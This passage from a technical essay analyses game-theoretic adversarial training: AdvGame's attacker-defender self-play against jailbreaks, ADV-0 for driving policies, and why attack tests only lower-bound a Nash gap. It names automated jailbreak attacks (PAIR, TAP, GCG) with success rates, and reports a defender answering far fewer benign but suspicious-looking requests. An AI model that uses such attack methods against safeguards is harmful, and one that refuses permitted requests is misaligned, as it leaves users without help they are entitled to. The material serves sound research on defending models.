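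This game is not zero-sum, because neither player does well if the defender produces gibberish, which is neither an answer nor a deflection. In a zero-sum version, the attacker would succeed by causing gibberish. Paulus and colleagues consider that task too easy to train a robust defender.

They claim that the game has a unique Nash equilibrium if each player can choose the probability of every output separately, without the limits of a network. The penalty makes each player's problem strongly concave, so every player has exactly one best response. The earlier copying game showed that this does not guarantee a unique equilibrium, so they also rely on the defender's best response being the same whatever the attacker does. The attacker has one best response to that fixed defender, so the equilibrium is unique.

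The extra step is valid if the rewritten request alone determines how good each response is. But the defender's reward depends on the original request, which it does not see. If a given wording comes from a benign request 90% of the time, the defender should usually answer it, but if a different attacker uses that wording mostly for harmful requests, the defender should deflect it. The best response therefore depends on the attacker, so the argument does not establish that the equilibrium is unique, although it may be.

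Paulus and colleagues do not prove that the defender is safe at equilibrium, and the penalty rules out complete safety. The best response to a request $x$ has the form

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{R(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model, $R$ the reward and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty. Every response that the starting model could give keeps some probability. With their value of $\beta=0.1$, a safe answer that the judge prefers 90% of the time gains on its harmful rival by a factor of about 3.5 billion. If the judge prefers it only 60% of the time, the factor is 58. An equilibrium defender is therefore only as safe as the judge is reliable.

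The measured results are strong. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded against Qwen2.5-7B. HarmBench is a standard set of harmful requests, and the first HarmBench row uses prompts prepared in advance. PAIR, TAP and GCG are automated attacks that adapt to the model under test.

| Attack | Original model | Self-RedTeam | AdvGame |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench, prepared prompts | 31.6 | 16.8 | 4.7 |
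| PAIR | 45.0 | 37.2 | 7.2 |
| TAP | 48.8 | 40.3 | 10.0 |
| GCG | 61.6 | 23.4 | 25.3 |
| AdvGame's attacker, ten attempts | 55.6 | 40.9 | 11.3 |

AdvGame left the model's general abilities mostly intact. But on one test of benign requests that look suspicious, the share that Llama3.1-8B answered fell from 98.8% to 69.9%, a larger loss than the "slightly decreased compliance" that Paulus and colleagues report. On a similar test, the share rose from 84.4% to 88.0%.

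Most of AdvGame's improvement over Self-RedTeam on the prepared prompts seems to come from comparing pairs of responses, and from the more stable training that this allows, rather than from the non-zero-sum payoffs. A variant closer to Self-RedTeam, with separate models and the new payoffs but a different training algorithm and numerical scores, had a success rate of 14.9%, much nearer to Self-RedTeam's 16.8% than to AdvGame's 4.7%.

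Most of the safety gain in Paulus and colleagues' experiments did not depend on an attacker that kept adapting. When they trained the attacker only to produce the right format, the attack success rate on the prepared prompts was 5.1%, only slightly above the full method's 4.7%. On the adversarial prompts of WildJailbreak, another collection, the rate was 16.6% with format-only training, 8.5% with the full method and 69.6% for the original model. Liu and colleagues found a larger benefit from adaptation. When they left out additional training on ordinary conversations, the success rate of WildJailbreak prompts against their 14-billion-parameter model fell from 74.2% to 51.4% after training against fixed attacks, and to 27.2% after self-play. Training against a changing opponent can thus make a model safer whether or not the two players approach an equilibrium.

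### A uniqueness claim for driving policies

*Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) makes a stronger claim for self-driving cars. Its method, ADV-0, trains a driving policy in simulated traffic while an adversary controls other vehicles. The adversary tries to lower the policy's total reward, which covers progress and comfort as well as collisions, so the core game is zero-sum. A penalty keeps the adversary close to realistic traffic.

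The paper's theorem states that idealised updates converge to a unique fixed point, which is a Nash equilibrium. The proof shows that the updates are a contraction: each one brings any two estimates of future rewards closer together by at least a fixed factor. Updates leave fixed points unchanged, so two different fixed points could not move closer together, and there is at most one. Unlike the uniqueness claim for AdvGame, the theorem also shows that the idealised updates converge to the equilibrium.

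A contraction of this kind determines the value of each traffic situation. Given those values, the penalty gives the adversary a single best response. But if two manoeuvres earn the driver the same reward, several driving policies can have the same value, unless a penalty applies to the driver too.

The theorem also assumes that the inner optimisation is exact, but ADV-0 only approximates it. ADV-0 generates a limited number of possible traffic movements and uses a quick estimate to judge which would reduce the driver's reward most. In a test with 12,800 full simulations, the estimate ranked pairs of candidates correctly 80% of the time. The attacks it selected left the driver with an average reward of 29.9, whereas the most damaging choices from the same candidates would have left 27.6.

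### Why attack tests give only a lower bound

That difference of 2.3 is a small example of how tests can reveal a Nash gap. For a classifier $\theta$ and an attack $a$ in a zero-sum game, the gap is

$$\max_{a'}L(\theta,a')-\min_{\theta'}L(\theta',a).$$

Testers cannot try every attack or train every possible classifier. If they try attacks $a_1,\dots,a_k$ and alternative classifiers $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_m$, they can calculate

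$$\max_{j}L(\theta,a_j)-\min_{i}L(\theta_i,a).$$

The worst attack the testers tried causes at most as much loss as the worst attack possible, and the best classifier they trained has at least as much loss as the best one possible. The estimated gap therefore never exceeds the true gap, apart from sampling error. A large estimate proves that the players are not in equilibrium, but a small one may only mean that the testers missed a stronger attack or a better classifier.

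The driving experiments illustrate this. The researchers trained drivers and adversaries both with and without the step that lets the adversary keep learning. The driver's average rewards were

| | Adversary without learning step | Adversary with learning step |
|---|---|---|
| Driver trained without it | 41.03 | 39.01 |
| Driver trained with it | 44.60 | 43.47 |

If these were the only strategies, the lower right cell would be a Nash equilibrium. The driver would do worse by switching to the other policy, and the adversary would do worse by switching to the other attack, so the gap within the table is zero. But a new adversary trained against the better driver might lower its reward well below 43.47. The adversary's advantage of 1.13 in the second row is also smaller than the typical variation between training runs.

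In a general-sum game, testers must also measure the right payoff. GCG succeeded against the AdvGame defender more than twice as often as AdvGame's own attacker, but this does not show that the attacker would gain by switching to GCG, because GCG produces unreadable text and AdvGame penalizes its attacker for straying from natural language. TAP is a fairer comparison because its prompts are readable. It succeeded against the Llama version of the defender 12.8% of the time, compared with 9.7% for ten attempts by AdvGame's attacker. Calculating the Nash gap would still require the attacker's full reward, including the penalty and the attacker's results on benign requests.

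To put an upper bound on how much either player could gain by deviating, researchers must prove that no permitted attack can raise the current classifier's loss above a certain level, and that no available classifier can reduce the loss under the current attack below a certain level. Both proofs are possible in the linear game of Balcan and colleagues, because the worst attack has a formula and retraining is a convex problem. For a language model, the attacks include every possible prompt and the alternative models include every setting of billions of weights, so a test that finds no profitable deviation still leaves the size of the possible gain unknown.
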